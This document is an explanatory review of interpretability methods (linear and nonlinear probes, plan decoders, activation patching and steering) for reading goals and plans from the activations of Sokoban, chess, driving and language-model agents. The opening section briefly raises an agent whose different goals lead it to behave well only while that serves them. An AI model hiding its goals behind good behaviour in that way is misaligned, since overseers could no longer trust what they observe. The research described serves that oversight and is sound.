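# Reading Goals and Plans from the Internal Activations of Learned Models

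## Activations, probes and decoders

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters, which are set by a training procedure that makes repeated small corrections rather than by a programmer. The finished network may play a board game, write prose or operate a computer. Its makers can inspect every number inside it, but they don't know what most of the numbers represent. Research on reading goals and plans from internal activations tries to identify, from the numbers alone, the outcome a network is working towards (its goal) and the steps it has selected to get there (its plan). The usual tool is a small statistical model, often just a weighted sum, that guesses the goal or plan from a snapshot of the network's internal state.

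An agent's behaviour is ambiguous evidence of its goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that an agent that keeps failing at a task may have the goal but lack the ability, and that an agent with quite different goals may behave well for as long as doing so serves them. Reading an agent's internal state might distinguish such cases. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate the general procedure. They searched the internal state of a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, for concepts a planner would need, then altered what they found to see whether the network's moves changed.

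### Where activations sit

A network consists of many simple units arranged in successive layers. For each input, every unit computes a number, called its activation. Researchers collect the numbers from one place in the network into a vector, which is also called an activation. Parameters stay fixed after training, but activations change with the input, so the network's momentary state must be reflected in its activations.

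Most current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate vector for each token position at each layer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the openly released OpenAI model that Arghal and colleagues studied, each vector has 2,880 numbers. Every layer contains an attention module, which carries information from one position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the equations. For layer 3, and leaving out some rescaling, they come to

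h₃ = h₂ + Attention(h₂) + MLP(h₂ + Attention(h₂)).

Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so whatever layer 3 contributes is still present at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it.

Anyone looking for a goal therefore has to choose where to look. In a model that generates text from left to right, the vector at the tenth token can reflect only the first ten tokens, so the position determines how much of the text the vector can reflect. Arghal and colleagues recorded activations from layers 7, 15 and 23, both at the last tokens before the model began its written reasoning and at the last tokens before it chose an action.

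### Codes spread over many units

Most units do not represent just one thing. Barez and colleagues describe how single units respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Information about any one property then spreads over many units and cannot be read from any single unit.

Suppose a network steers a robot to the left or right exit of a room, and an experimenter records three of the network's units in six runs.

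| Run | Goal | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 is on in two of the "left" runs and one of the "right" runs, so the best guess from it alone is correct in four of the six runs. The other two units do no better. Pairs fail as well. For example, units 1 and 2 have the values 1 and 0 in both run 2 and run 4, although the goals differ. The weighted sum in the last column, with weights 1, 1 and −1, gives the correct goal in every run.

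The three numbers are also the coordinates of a point in space. The weights (1, 1, −1) give a direction in that space, and the weighted sum measures how far along it the point lies. The same units could represent a second property without disturbing the first if its direction were at right angles to the first, as (1, −1, 0) is. With three units, at most three directions can all be at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more properties than they have units by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which causes some interference. Barez and colleagues consider this unproven for large language models, because units with several meanings can also arise in other ways.

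### The linear probe

Nobody can find such weights by eye among 2,880 units, so researchers learn them from labelled examples. The method goes back, for deep networks, to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who likened their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network at once. For an activation h and K possible answers, a linear probe computes

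p = softmax(Wh + b).

W is a table of weights with one row per answer, b adds one constant per answer, and Wh + b is a list of K scores. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. In the robot example, suppose the score for "left" is unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3 − 0.5 and the score for "right" is always 0. Run 2 then gives scores of 0.5 and 0, so the probability of "left" is about 62%. Multiplying the weights and constant by ten changes the scores to 5 and 0, which raises the probability above 99% but leaves the answer the same.

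To train a probe, the experimenter runs the network on many inputs, stores the activation from the chosen layer and position each time, and labels it, for example with the goal set for that run or the action the agent went on to take. An optimiser adjusts W and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible (that is, to minimise the cross-entropy), while the network stays frozen. Alain and Bengio note that this fitting problem is convex, so a poor score cannot result from the optimiser getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

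The last step is to test the probe on inputs that were not used to fit it, because a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, when the activation has more numbers than there are examples. The early layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, have a few million units, so Alain and Bengio gave their probes only a random subset of them to avoid overfitting, which would have made the measurements meaningless. When the probe is for an agent, each episode has to go entirely into either the training set or the test set, because successive steps of one episode look much alike.

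A good probe score means that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the target, so it reflects the form of the information more than the amount. Alain and Bengio put probes along ResNet-50, another image classifier, and the error in naming the object fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last block, even though no layer can hold more information about the picture than the layer before it. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of its raw bytes. The bytes contain more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. So when a probe for a goal fails at layer 3 and succeeds at layer 20, the goal did not necessarily arise between those layers. It may have been in the prompt from the start, in a form that no weighted sum could pick up, or attention may have carried it over from another token position.

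### Two-layer probes, sequence decoders and text decoders

Some patterns defeat every weighted sum. Suppose the goal is "left" exactly when one of two units is on and the other off. No choice of two weights and a threshold gets all four combinations right. A two-layer probe can do it:

p = softmax(W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. One hidden unit computes ReLU(unit 1 − unit 2), the other ReLU(unit 2 − unit 1), and their sum is 1 in just the two cases wanted. The price is size. To sort GPT-OSS-20B activations into five classes, a linear probe needs 14,405 parameters; with a hidden layer of 1,024 units, the width that Arghal and colleagues chose, the number rises to nearly three million.

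A probe that returns one label at a time is poorly suited to reading a plan, which is a sequence of actions. Arghal and colleagues built a decoder that takes the activations of three tokens and outputs ten future actions at once. The decoder is a small transformer with ten learned query vectors, one for each step, that draw on the three activations. If it had produced the actions one after another, it could have based each prediction partly on the previous ones (for example, predicting another move up after two moves up), and a coherent route might have come from the decoder rather than the activations. A prediction of the first N actions counts as correct only if all N match, so random guessing among four moves succeeds with probability 0.25 to the power N.

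The most flexible decoders produce sentences, and Barez and colleagues describe two. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a second prompt, written so that the model's continuation describes what the activation contains. LatentQA fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about activations, such as how the assistant intends to phrase its reply. Decoders like LatentQA have the advantage of not needing a fixed list of possible goals. But they may reconstruct the original prompt from the activation and infer the answer from that prompt, a failure that Barez and colleagues report is common.

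### The case for linear readouts

Researchers usually try a linear probe first, partly because it has so little capacity to compute the answer itself, and partly because the network uses similar operations. Attention modules and MLPs both begin by multiplying the residual stream by matrices, and the last step of a language model computes the score of each possible next token as a weighted sum. Every later component can therefore read, in a single step, a property that lies along one direction, whether or not any component uses it. A two-layer probe, by contrast, may depend on a computation that the network never performs.

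Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) turn this into a theorem in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. They assume that layers add their outputs to the residual stream, that all token positions share the same parameters, and that the part of attention that carries content between positions and the final computation of token scores both act linearly on the stream. Suppose a weighted sum w·h of the activation vector h recovers a property in every context, such as "France", which both the word itself and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" express. Contexts with the same value of the property must give the same w·h, so their activations can differ only at right angles to w. For a yes-or-no property, everything relevant to that sum lies along one direction, whatever the wording.

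The argument is sound, but it only describes the form of properties that are already linearly decodable, and it does not show that goals are among them. Saurez and colleagues give a reason to expect linear codes in general. A vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so tokens with something in common are pushed towards shared directions. They also trained a small transformer on modular division, with a two-layer network in place of the usual linear output step. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some runs the model happened to arrange its numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too.

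This supports the claim that linear output encourages linear codes. It also shows what happens without that pressure, which is incomplete inside a transformer because each MLP applies a nonlinear step after its weighted sums. Saurez and colleagues exempt the mechanism that attention uses to select positions. A goal might well act through that mechanism, by determining which parts of the input matter.

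Other theoretical work leaves similar gaps. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs a transformer that holds the symbols of a grammar in small linear subspaces, but it is not known how ordinary training would produce such a transformer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, observe that the main earlier proofs cover only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear codes in the middle layers. Nobody has yet explained this mismatch. Linear encoding of goals is a reasonable starting assumption, but it has to be tested in each network.

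### What a failed linear probe leaves open

A probe may fail because its target is absent or because the model represents the target under a different description. Lee and colleagues recount the second problem in OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for "mine" or "yours", from the standpoint of the player to move, reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Colour depends on ownership combined with whose turn it is, a one-or-the-other pattern that no weighted sum can capture. The risk is worse for goal probes, because researchers have no rulebook to guide their choice of labels.

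A linear probe may fail because of how the activations are arranged. If the activations for one goal formed a shell around those for another, no weighted sum would separate them, and Lee and colleagues list a recurrent network that encodes token position in such concentric layers. They also cite work on two language models that had learned both the capitals of countries and the chief executives of companies well. The models encoded facts about frequently paired items, such as countries and capitals, linearly, but not the facts about chief executives.

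A linear probe may also fail because its setup makes the task impossible, whatever the model encodes. Arghal and colleagues tested what GPT-OSS-20B represents about a maze. On grids of 11 by 11 cells, a linear probe identified 39.1% of cells correctly, compared with 75.7% for a two-layer probe. They conclude that the model encodes its surroundings nonlinearly, but the comparison does not quite support this. Both probes received the activation together with the coordinates of the cell in question, and a linear probe can only add the two contributions. For any given maze, it has to divide the grid into a few patches with straight borders, so it could not reproduce scattered walls however the model encoded them. A separate linear probe for each cell would have been a fairer test.

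For these reasons, Lee and colleagues want every claim of linear encoding to specify the model, the location within it, the exact property and the data. A negative result needs to specify the same four things.

### Patching and steering

Probes only observe. Two further techniques change the activations and record what the network then does.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another. An experimenter might run the robot network once with the left exit as its goal and once with the right, then repeat the first run with the activation at one layer replaced by the one from the second. The later layers compute as usual. The effect of the patch is the resulting change in some measure of the output, such as the score for turning left.

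Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activation h during a run, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector can be a row of weights from a linear probe, or the average activation in runs with one goal minus the average in runs with another. Patching inserts values that the network has produced, while a strong steering vector can push activations to values the network never produces on its own. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that works on one set of inputs may fail on another, and that steering sometimes produces the intended behaviour through an unintended mechanism.

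## Reading plans in networks that play games

The rules of a game are fixed and known, so a researcher can state exactly what a plan would consist of, check later whether the player carried it out, and build positions to test it. The fullest example is the Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around an 8-by-8 grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. A careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player runs into the problem.

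The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design from 2019. It learned Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, which means it tried moves and received rewards but had no built-in component for predicting how a move would change the board. Systems such as MuZero have such a component and search through its predictions before they act. DRC agents nevertheless outperform MuZero at Sokoban, and they solve more levels when they get extra computing time before the first move. Either planning or a large stock of good rules of thumb would explain these results.

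The agent has three layers. Each has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers at each of the 8 by 8 positions. Most of the computation at a position uses that position and its immediate neighbours. All three layers run three times (three internal ticks) before every move, and the memory carries over from one move to the next.

Bush and colleagues call such an agent a planner if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They do not require an explicit world model, so whether model-free agents can be planners remains an open question.

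### Two targets and a probe with 160 weights

Because a move in Sokoban affects only nearby squares, Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. They chose two targets for each square. The agent approach direction is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. If the agent is about to push a box two squares to the right and then one up, the three squares the box leaves have the box push directions "right", "right" and "up".

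The experimenters let each episode run to its end, then used the agent's own behaviour to label every square at every step. The labels therefore describe what the agent will do, whether or not it is a good idea.

The main probe reads the 32 numbers at one position of one layer and scores the five answers, which takes 32 × 5 = 160 weights. Bush and colleagues trained it on 3,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000 episodes in other levels. Since the agent never touches most squares again, they measured success by macro F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 for an answer such as "up" is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the probe's "up" answers that are right and the fraction of true "up" squares it finds. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five answers. If 80% of squares had the label "never", a probe that always answered "never" would be 80% accurate, but its macro F1 would be about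 0.18.

As an input baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation, which has seven numbers per square. The probes on activations did much better at all three layers, but this is unsurprising because the contents of a single square reveal little about what the agent will do there later. Giving the probes a patch of 3 by 3 squares (1,440 weights) was a more informative test. The baseline improved considerably, since its input now included nearby walls and boxes, while the probes on activations hardly improved. If the network had spread its information about a square over the neighbouring positions, the larger patch should have helped them too. The network apparently gathers the relevant information from elsewhere on the board and stores the result at the square itself. Researchers can therefore draw the plan on the board, and also alter it one square at a time.

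### The decoded plan and extra thinking time

The decoded directions, drawn as arrows, usually form connected paths from particular boxes to particular marked squares. These paths often make up a complete solution early in the episode. Most of the mistakes concern the agent's walking between pushes, and they tend to disappear within a few moves. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network works out the box routes and then fits the walking around them.

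The arrows also change while the agent stands still. In 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues held the agent in place for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded the plan after each tick. The macro F1 rose over these ticks for both targets. Because the labels record later behaviour, the rise shows that the plan was moving closer to what the agent eventually did. It doesn't show that the plan was getting better, since a bad plan would score just as well if the agent stuck to it.

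They also looked at when this ability appears in training, by saving a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. Copies whose plans could be decoded more accurately also solved more additional levels when given extra thinking time. The correlation is strong, but two abilities that both grow with training would correlate even if neither depended on the other, so changing the plan directly is a better test of whether one depends on the other.

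### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues steered the agent with the probe's weights. For example, to make the network represent a square as "never", they added the probe's 32 weights for that answer to the activation at the square's position.

They built two sets of levels in which the agent normally takes a short route, although a longer one also works. In the agent-route levels, the agent can reach the area containing the boxes by a short or a long path. In the box-route levels, three boxes stand next to marked squares, and the fourth can reach its square by a short or a long route. Reflecting and rotating the 25 designs of each type produced 200 levels.

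At every step, the experimenters added the vector for "never" along the short route. Until the agent had made the first move or push of the long route, they also added one direction vector at the start of that route. The intervention did not specify the rest of the long route. The experimenters counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with vectors from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar length.

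| Layer | Agent routes: probe vectors | Agent routes: random vectors | Box routes: probe vectors | Box routes: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors beat the random vectors in every case, but the random results for agent routes can vary widely. Each is an average over five random probes, and at layer 3 the standard deviation is 37.9 points around a mean of 27.8. For the spread to be that large, at least one of the five random probes must have steered the agent in more than two thirds of the levels. Perhaps any strong disturbance along the short path can send the agent the other way. The box routes at layer 3 give cleaner evidence, because random vectors almost never worked there and their standard deviation was only 5.4 points.

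In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the probe also decodes a new plan along the longer route after the intervention. The agent seems to have replanned rather than been pushed off course one move at a time.

### How well the agent meets the three conditions

The evidence that the agent forms plans is strong, because simple probes recover connected sequences of future moves from single positions, well before the agent makes those moves. The evidence that plans influence its actions is also strong, at least in levels with two workable routes. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is weaker, because Bush and colleagues rely on examples from hand-made levels to support this claim.

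In one example, the decoded plan first sends a box down a corridor, the shortest way to a marked square. The box would block the corridor, so the agent could not reach the side it needs to push from next or another box further on. Over the following ticks, a longer route replaces this one. In other examples, the plan first sends two boxes to the same marked square and then changes one box's destination, or it changes to go around a wall that appears mid-episode. The network forms box routes even on boards from which the experimenters removed the agent, although these routes sometimes disappear many steps later, which remains unexplained.

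These examples show bad routes disappearing, but not why. The network may predict where a route leads and reject it for that reason, or local rules may erase arrows next to obstacles without evaluating the route at all. Probes can't settle this because they read only the plan, not the process that revises it.

### Harder levels and single-move interventions

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used similar probes to study another DRC agent at about the same time. They object that most of the simple levels used by Bush and colleagues don't require long-term planning. The objection is fair for the steering test, but not for the decoding results, which come from ordinary levels.

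Their own tests used a standard set of about 3,400 hard levels that a greedy player cannot solve. The probe for box directions reached an F1 score of 86.4% on these levels, and the probe for the agent's directions reached 72.3%, leaving out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

Taufeeque and colleagues also intervened differently. A fixed vector may be too weak in one position and too strong in another, so they computed the smallest change that raises the score for the desired direction to a chosen level α. For an activation h and probe weights p, this is

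h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖².

If the score p·h is 4 and α is 30, the change adds 26. If the score already exceeds α, it stays the same. The researchers also set the scores of the other answers to zero, then recorded how often the next move followed the new direction.

The box probe succeeded in 49.3% of cases on average. It tended to fail when the new direction would have made the level unsolvable, for example by pushing a box against a wall that the box would later have to leave. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without creating an obvious dead end, which raised the figure to 82.5%. For the probe of the agent's own direction, the two figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

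The last result and the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues report for agent routes come from different tests, so they don't contradict each other. Bush and colleagues chose between two workable routes and suppressed the whole short one at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations at a single square to try to force an arbitrary turn, while those at all the other squares still encoded the old plan. When they stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. So the decoded plan controls behaviour on hard levels, mainly through the boxes, but changing one square often can't override the rest of the plan.

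The agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward. It apparently learned to do this to gain computing time when its plan was poor. On hard levels, the F1 score of the box plan was 51.1% at the start of these circles, compared with 68.1% at the same time steps in other episodes. The score then rose faster than usual, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.

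Taufeeque and colleagues were more cautious than Bush and colleagues about plan evaluation. They defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They found no sign that the agent held several plans at once, and a probe for a plan's value failed. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense.

### How the network builds and prunes its routes

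In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, an overlapping team (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) revised that account after inspecting the network's parts one by one. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers at every position on the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. Of the 96 channels, 59 carry routes. A typical one is active on exactly the squares from which a box will move right, so it can be read without computing a weighted sum.

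To check this division, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step, so the network had to recompute it from the current view. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the size of the other group, still lowered it by 41.3%.

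The network's weights then revealed how a route comes about:

1. Filters that respond to the picture of the board switch on short pieces of route next to boxes and marked squares.
2. Connections between neighbouring positions extend these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. The connections for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
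3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same connections carry these values back along the route, which erases its last steps and lets an alternative emerge.
4. Where two directions compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections responsible in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

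They found the extension and competition mechanisms in four other independently trained networks as well.

This provides much of the missing evidence on evaluation. The network represents where a push would take a box, and a route that runs into an obstacle loses for that reason. The network compares workable routes more crudely. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 points, but the strength of a path channel does not reflect the length of the route. Short routes usually win because their two ends meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. They regard the channels as similar to a value function, an internal estimate of how good an action is, and describe the network as a learned system that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Their evidence that the network tests whether a route is possible is much stronger than their evidence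 that it weighs how good two possible routes are.

Taufeeque and colleagues also criticise probes in the follow-up. In interventions on single moves, changing the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe, and changing the agent channels succeeded in 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the earlier agent probe. They explain that the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, and conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation". The difference is large for the agent's moves but smaller than the combined margins of error for boxes, so their conclusion is too strong for the box probe.

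### Look-ahead in a chess network

Before the Sokoban papers, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found representations of future moves inside Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with a search through possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. It processes each position in a single pass and outputs a probability for every legal move. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token.

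They used chess puzzles with a single winning line and kept those that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, about 22,500 out of 900,000. They then tried to read the third move of the line, which is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. Their probe scores every square y as a possible destination of that move:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁) + c.

Here h_y is the activation at square y, h₁ is the activation at the destination of the first move, and U, V and c are learned. The probe is bilinear because it multiplies two activations together. Attention modules use the same form to decide which positions to connect. The probe found the correct square in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

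Jenner and colleagues used patching to show that the information affects Leela's choice of move. They made small changes to a position, such as adding a pawn, that altered Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original run, one square at a time. At layer 10, copying the activations at the third move's destination square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares unrelated to the first move, the third move or the alteration, the largest effect averaged 0.55. They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting one of this head's attention weights to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the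 puzzles.

These results concern one line of play in positions selected because they seem to require look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela processes alternative lines and information up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly with the position.

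A network can represent a winning plan and still choose a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations at each layer of the same network directly into move probabilities, skipping the later layers. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. The look-ahead seemed intact in these cases. The bilinear probe still identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues had identified still reduced the probability of the right move. In 97% of these puzzles, the part of the network that estimates winning chances rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose.

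Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a learned preference for safe play. The correct move involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and Leela mostly replaced it with a quiet move. When they steered the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. But in a general collection of puzzles, the same steering also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so some of the gain must come from making Leela more aggressive overall rather than from releasing a solution it had already found. Still, anyone who took the winning line read from Leela's middle layers to be its plan would have predicted the wrong move.

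### Subgoals in a sequence model and plans on the road

The Sokoban and chess networks learned to choose good moves, but a network that only learns to predict what other agents do can also come to represent those agents' goals. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained a small transformer on recordings of agents that visited coloured places on a grid in a set order. The recordings contained the agents' observations and actions, but no rewards or indication of where an agent was heading.

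Linear probes could still read the current subgoal from the transformer's residual stream, with growing confidence as the agent's path revealed more of it. The experiment shows that predicting the next action was enough to make the model represent subgoals. It does not show that a researcher could discover unknown subgoals this way, because Kobayashi and colleagues needed the true subgoals to train the probes. While the model is predicting recorded actions, the subgoal it represents is the recorded agent's, and that subgoal guides the model's own actions only when the model starts choosing them.

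To test this second role, they froze the model and trained one matrix U for each subgoal, which changes an activation e to e + Ue. Switching between the matrices in the right order led the model through longer sequences of places, in orders it had never seen. Control worked best when they inserted the matrices near the middle of the network, whereas the probes worked from the middle to the last layer, so the best layer for reading a subgoal may not be the best one for changing it. However, the matrices learned from labelled examples of good routes, so part of the skill may come from them and not from what the model already represented.

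In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the method, previously used on puzzles, to simulated traffic. They divided the area around a car into 64 cells and trained linear probes to predict which cell the car or another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They tested three driving models, two trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. Probes on the activations were better than probes on the raw input at predicting where other vehicles would be, mostly in easy cases such as driving straight ahead. They also examined two of the models before simulated collisions and found that both began to represent the nearby vehicle clearly only in the last second, too late to avoid it.

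Jeon and colleagues then altered the predicted position of another vehicle, either to put it in the car's path or to correct a wrong prediction. The car's decoded plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for one imitation model, 40 of 64 for the other and 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning model. They judged success by the output of a second probe, not by where the car went, so the experiment links the prediction about other traffic to the represented plan but does not test whether changing the plan changes the driving.

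## How goals and intentions differ from simpler targets

The probes for the Sokoban and chess networks recovered future moves, and the experimenters could check most readings against what the network did next. A goal is harder to check because several goals can lead to the same moves. A small example helps distinguish the possible targets. An agent moves around a grid that contains a key, a door and an exit. The exit is behind the door, which opens when the agent picks up the key.

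### Six targets in one grid

The simplest target is the present state, such as whether the door is shut or whether the key is to the agent's left. These facts don't depend on what the agent does next, so a readout of them only has to track the agent's surroundings.

A readout of the next action also has to depend on which agent is acting, since two agents in the same square may move in different directions. Predicting a sequence of actions, such as "left, left, up, right", also requires tracking the order of the moves and their effects. The fourth move starts from a square the agent has not reached yet, so the agent's habits in its present square are not enough to predict it.

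An agent can produce a long sequence of actions without planning it. After thousands of episodes in the same grid, it might walk to the key and then to the exit out of habit. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) recounts that psychologists call behaviour habitual if it is fairly insensitive to the value of its outcome, and goal-directed if the agent selects its actions for their outcomes. A readout of a plan therefore has to track whether the sequence depends on its expected consequences. If a new wall closes off the last corridor, a plan should change at once, including its first steps if the detour starts there, while a habitual sequence stays the same until the agent runs into the wall.

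A readout of the goal has to stay the same through most of these changes. The wall alters the plan, but the agent is still trying to reach the exit. The readout also has to distinguish the goal from subgoals. While the agent is fetching the key on its way to the exit, the key is its subgoal and the exit is still its goal.

An intention is a goal or plan the agent has committed to. An agent might represent a route to the exit without intending to take it, because it is comparing routes or predicts that another agent will go that way. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a framework for testing whether language models represent possible futures, draws on psychological work that separates simulation, prediction, intention and planning. A readout of an intention should be positive only once the agent has settled on the outcome for itself.

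The order reflects how much a readout has to rule out, not stages that every agent goes through. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that even a thermostat plausibly has a goal, such as a temperature of 70 degrees, although nothing in it corresponds to a sequence of future actions.

### Separating the goal from the next move

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a probe reads the agent's goal, which is either to collect the key or to leave by the exit. Both goals require the key, so the agent always walks towards it first. The researcher puts the key on the left in half the episodes and on the right in the rest, with each goal equally common in both halves.

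| Key's position | Goal | First move | Answer based on the move alone | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | collect key | left | collect key | yes |
| left | leave | left | collect key | no |
| right | collect key | right | leave | no |
| right | leave | right | leave | yes |

A probe that reads only the next move has to give the same answer in the first two rows, and the same answer in the last two. Each move occurs equally often with each goal, so the probe scores 50% whichever answers it gives. The key's position doesn't help either, since it always matches the first move. If the data were unbalanced, with 80% of the left moves coming from episodes with the goal "collect key" and 80% of the right moves from episodes with the goal "leave", the same probe would score 80% while still reading only the next move.

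Even when a design is balanced, a probe may be able to infer the goal from other information. Suppose the door is open from the start and the key and the exit lie on opposite sides, so that the two goals lead to opposite moves. The researcher can again combine each goal equally often with each move by swapping the sides. A probe that used only the move or only the layout would then score 50%. Together, however, the move and the layout determine the goal, since an agent that moves left when the key is on the left must be heading for the key. A two-layer probe could combine the two and score 100% on activations that contain no separate representation of the goal.

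In the design with the shut door, a score well above 50% means that the activations contain information about the goal beyond the layout and the first move. That information might still be a later move, because the two kinds of agent's paths diverge at the key. To rule out the whole action sequence as the explanation, the researcher needs several routes to each goal and must test the probe on routes absent from its training data.

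Sion used the same logic to look for routes that a language model considers but does not take. In an early version, a decoder could find the unchosen route by elimination once it had identified the chosen one. Sion then built pairs of worlds in which the model makes the same choice and computes identical vectors for the two remaining destinations, but the one that leads onwards differs between the worlds. A decoder that receives only the choice and those vectors must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is right in at most one. With these clues held constant, the decoder was 52.1% accurate, not reliably different from chance. The model may still represent the unchosen route in a form that this decoder could not detect.

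### Whose goal it is

Chalmers distinguishes a concept (exit) from a proposition (that the agent reaches the exit) and from an attitude towards that proposition, such as believing, desiring, intending or supposing it. Knowing which concepts are active reveals little about how the system combines them. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, he notes, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or a prohibition on it. Knowing the proposition is not enough to identify a goal either, since a system may represent that banks often deny loans to members of some group because it believes this or because it has this as a goal.

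In the grid, "the agent reaches the exit" could be the agent's goal, its forecast, a supposition it makes while comparing routes, or someone else's goal. If it is the agent's goal in every training example, a probe may learn to detect the proposition, whatever the agent's attitude toward it. On Chalmers's account, a full readout would have to name both the proposition and the attitude. He proposes "thought logging" as a long-term aim, which would record all of a system's most relevant propositional attitudes over time.

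Chalmers also separates occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which are stored and can become active. He locates a network's occurrent attitudes in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights. A probe on activations can therefore miss a goal that the current input has not triggered, so a negative result in one situation does not show that the system lacks the goal.

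With language models, it is especially important to ask whose goal a probe has found, because prompts often contain other people's goals. A prompt may include the user's goal, a story character's goal, or a goal that an instruction forbids. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, trained probes on a user's goal. In each message, a person shares something they made and wants either recognition or a frank evaluation. The two versions end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." An earlier clause indicates which response the sender wants, for example by mentioning that they are proud of the piece or would rather hear about its flaws now.

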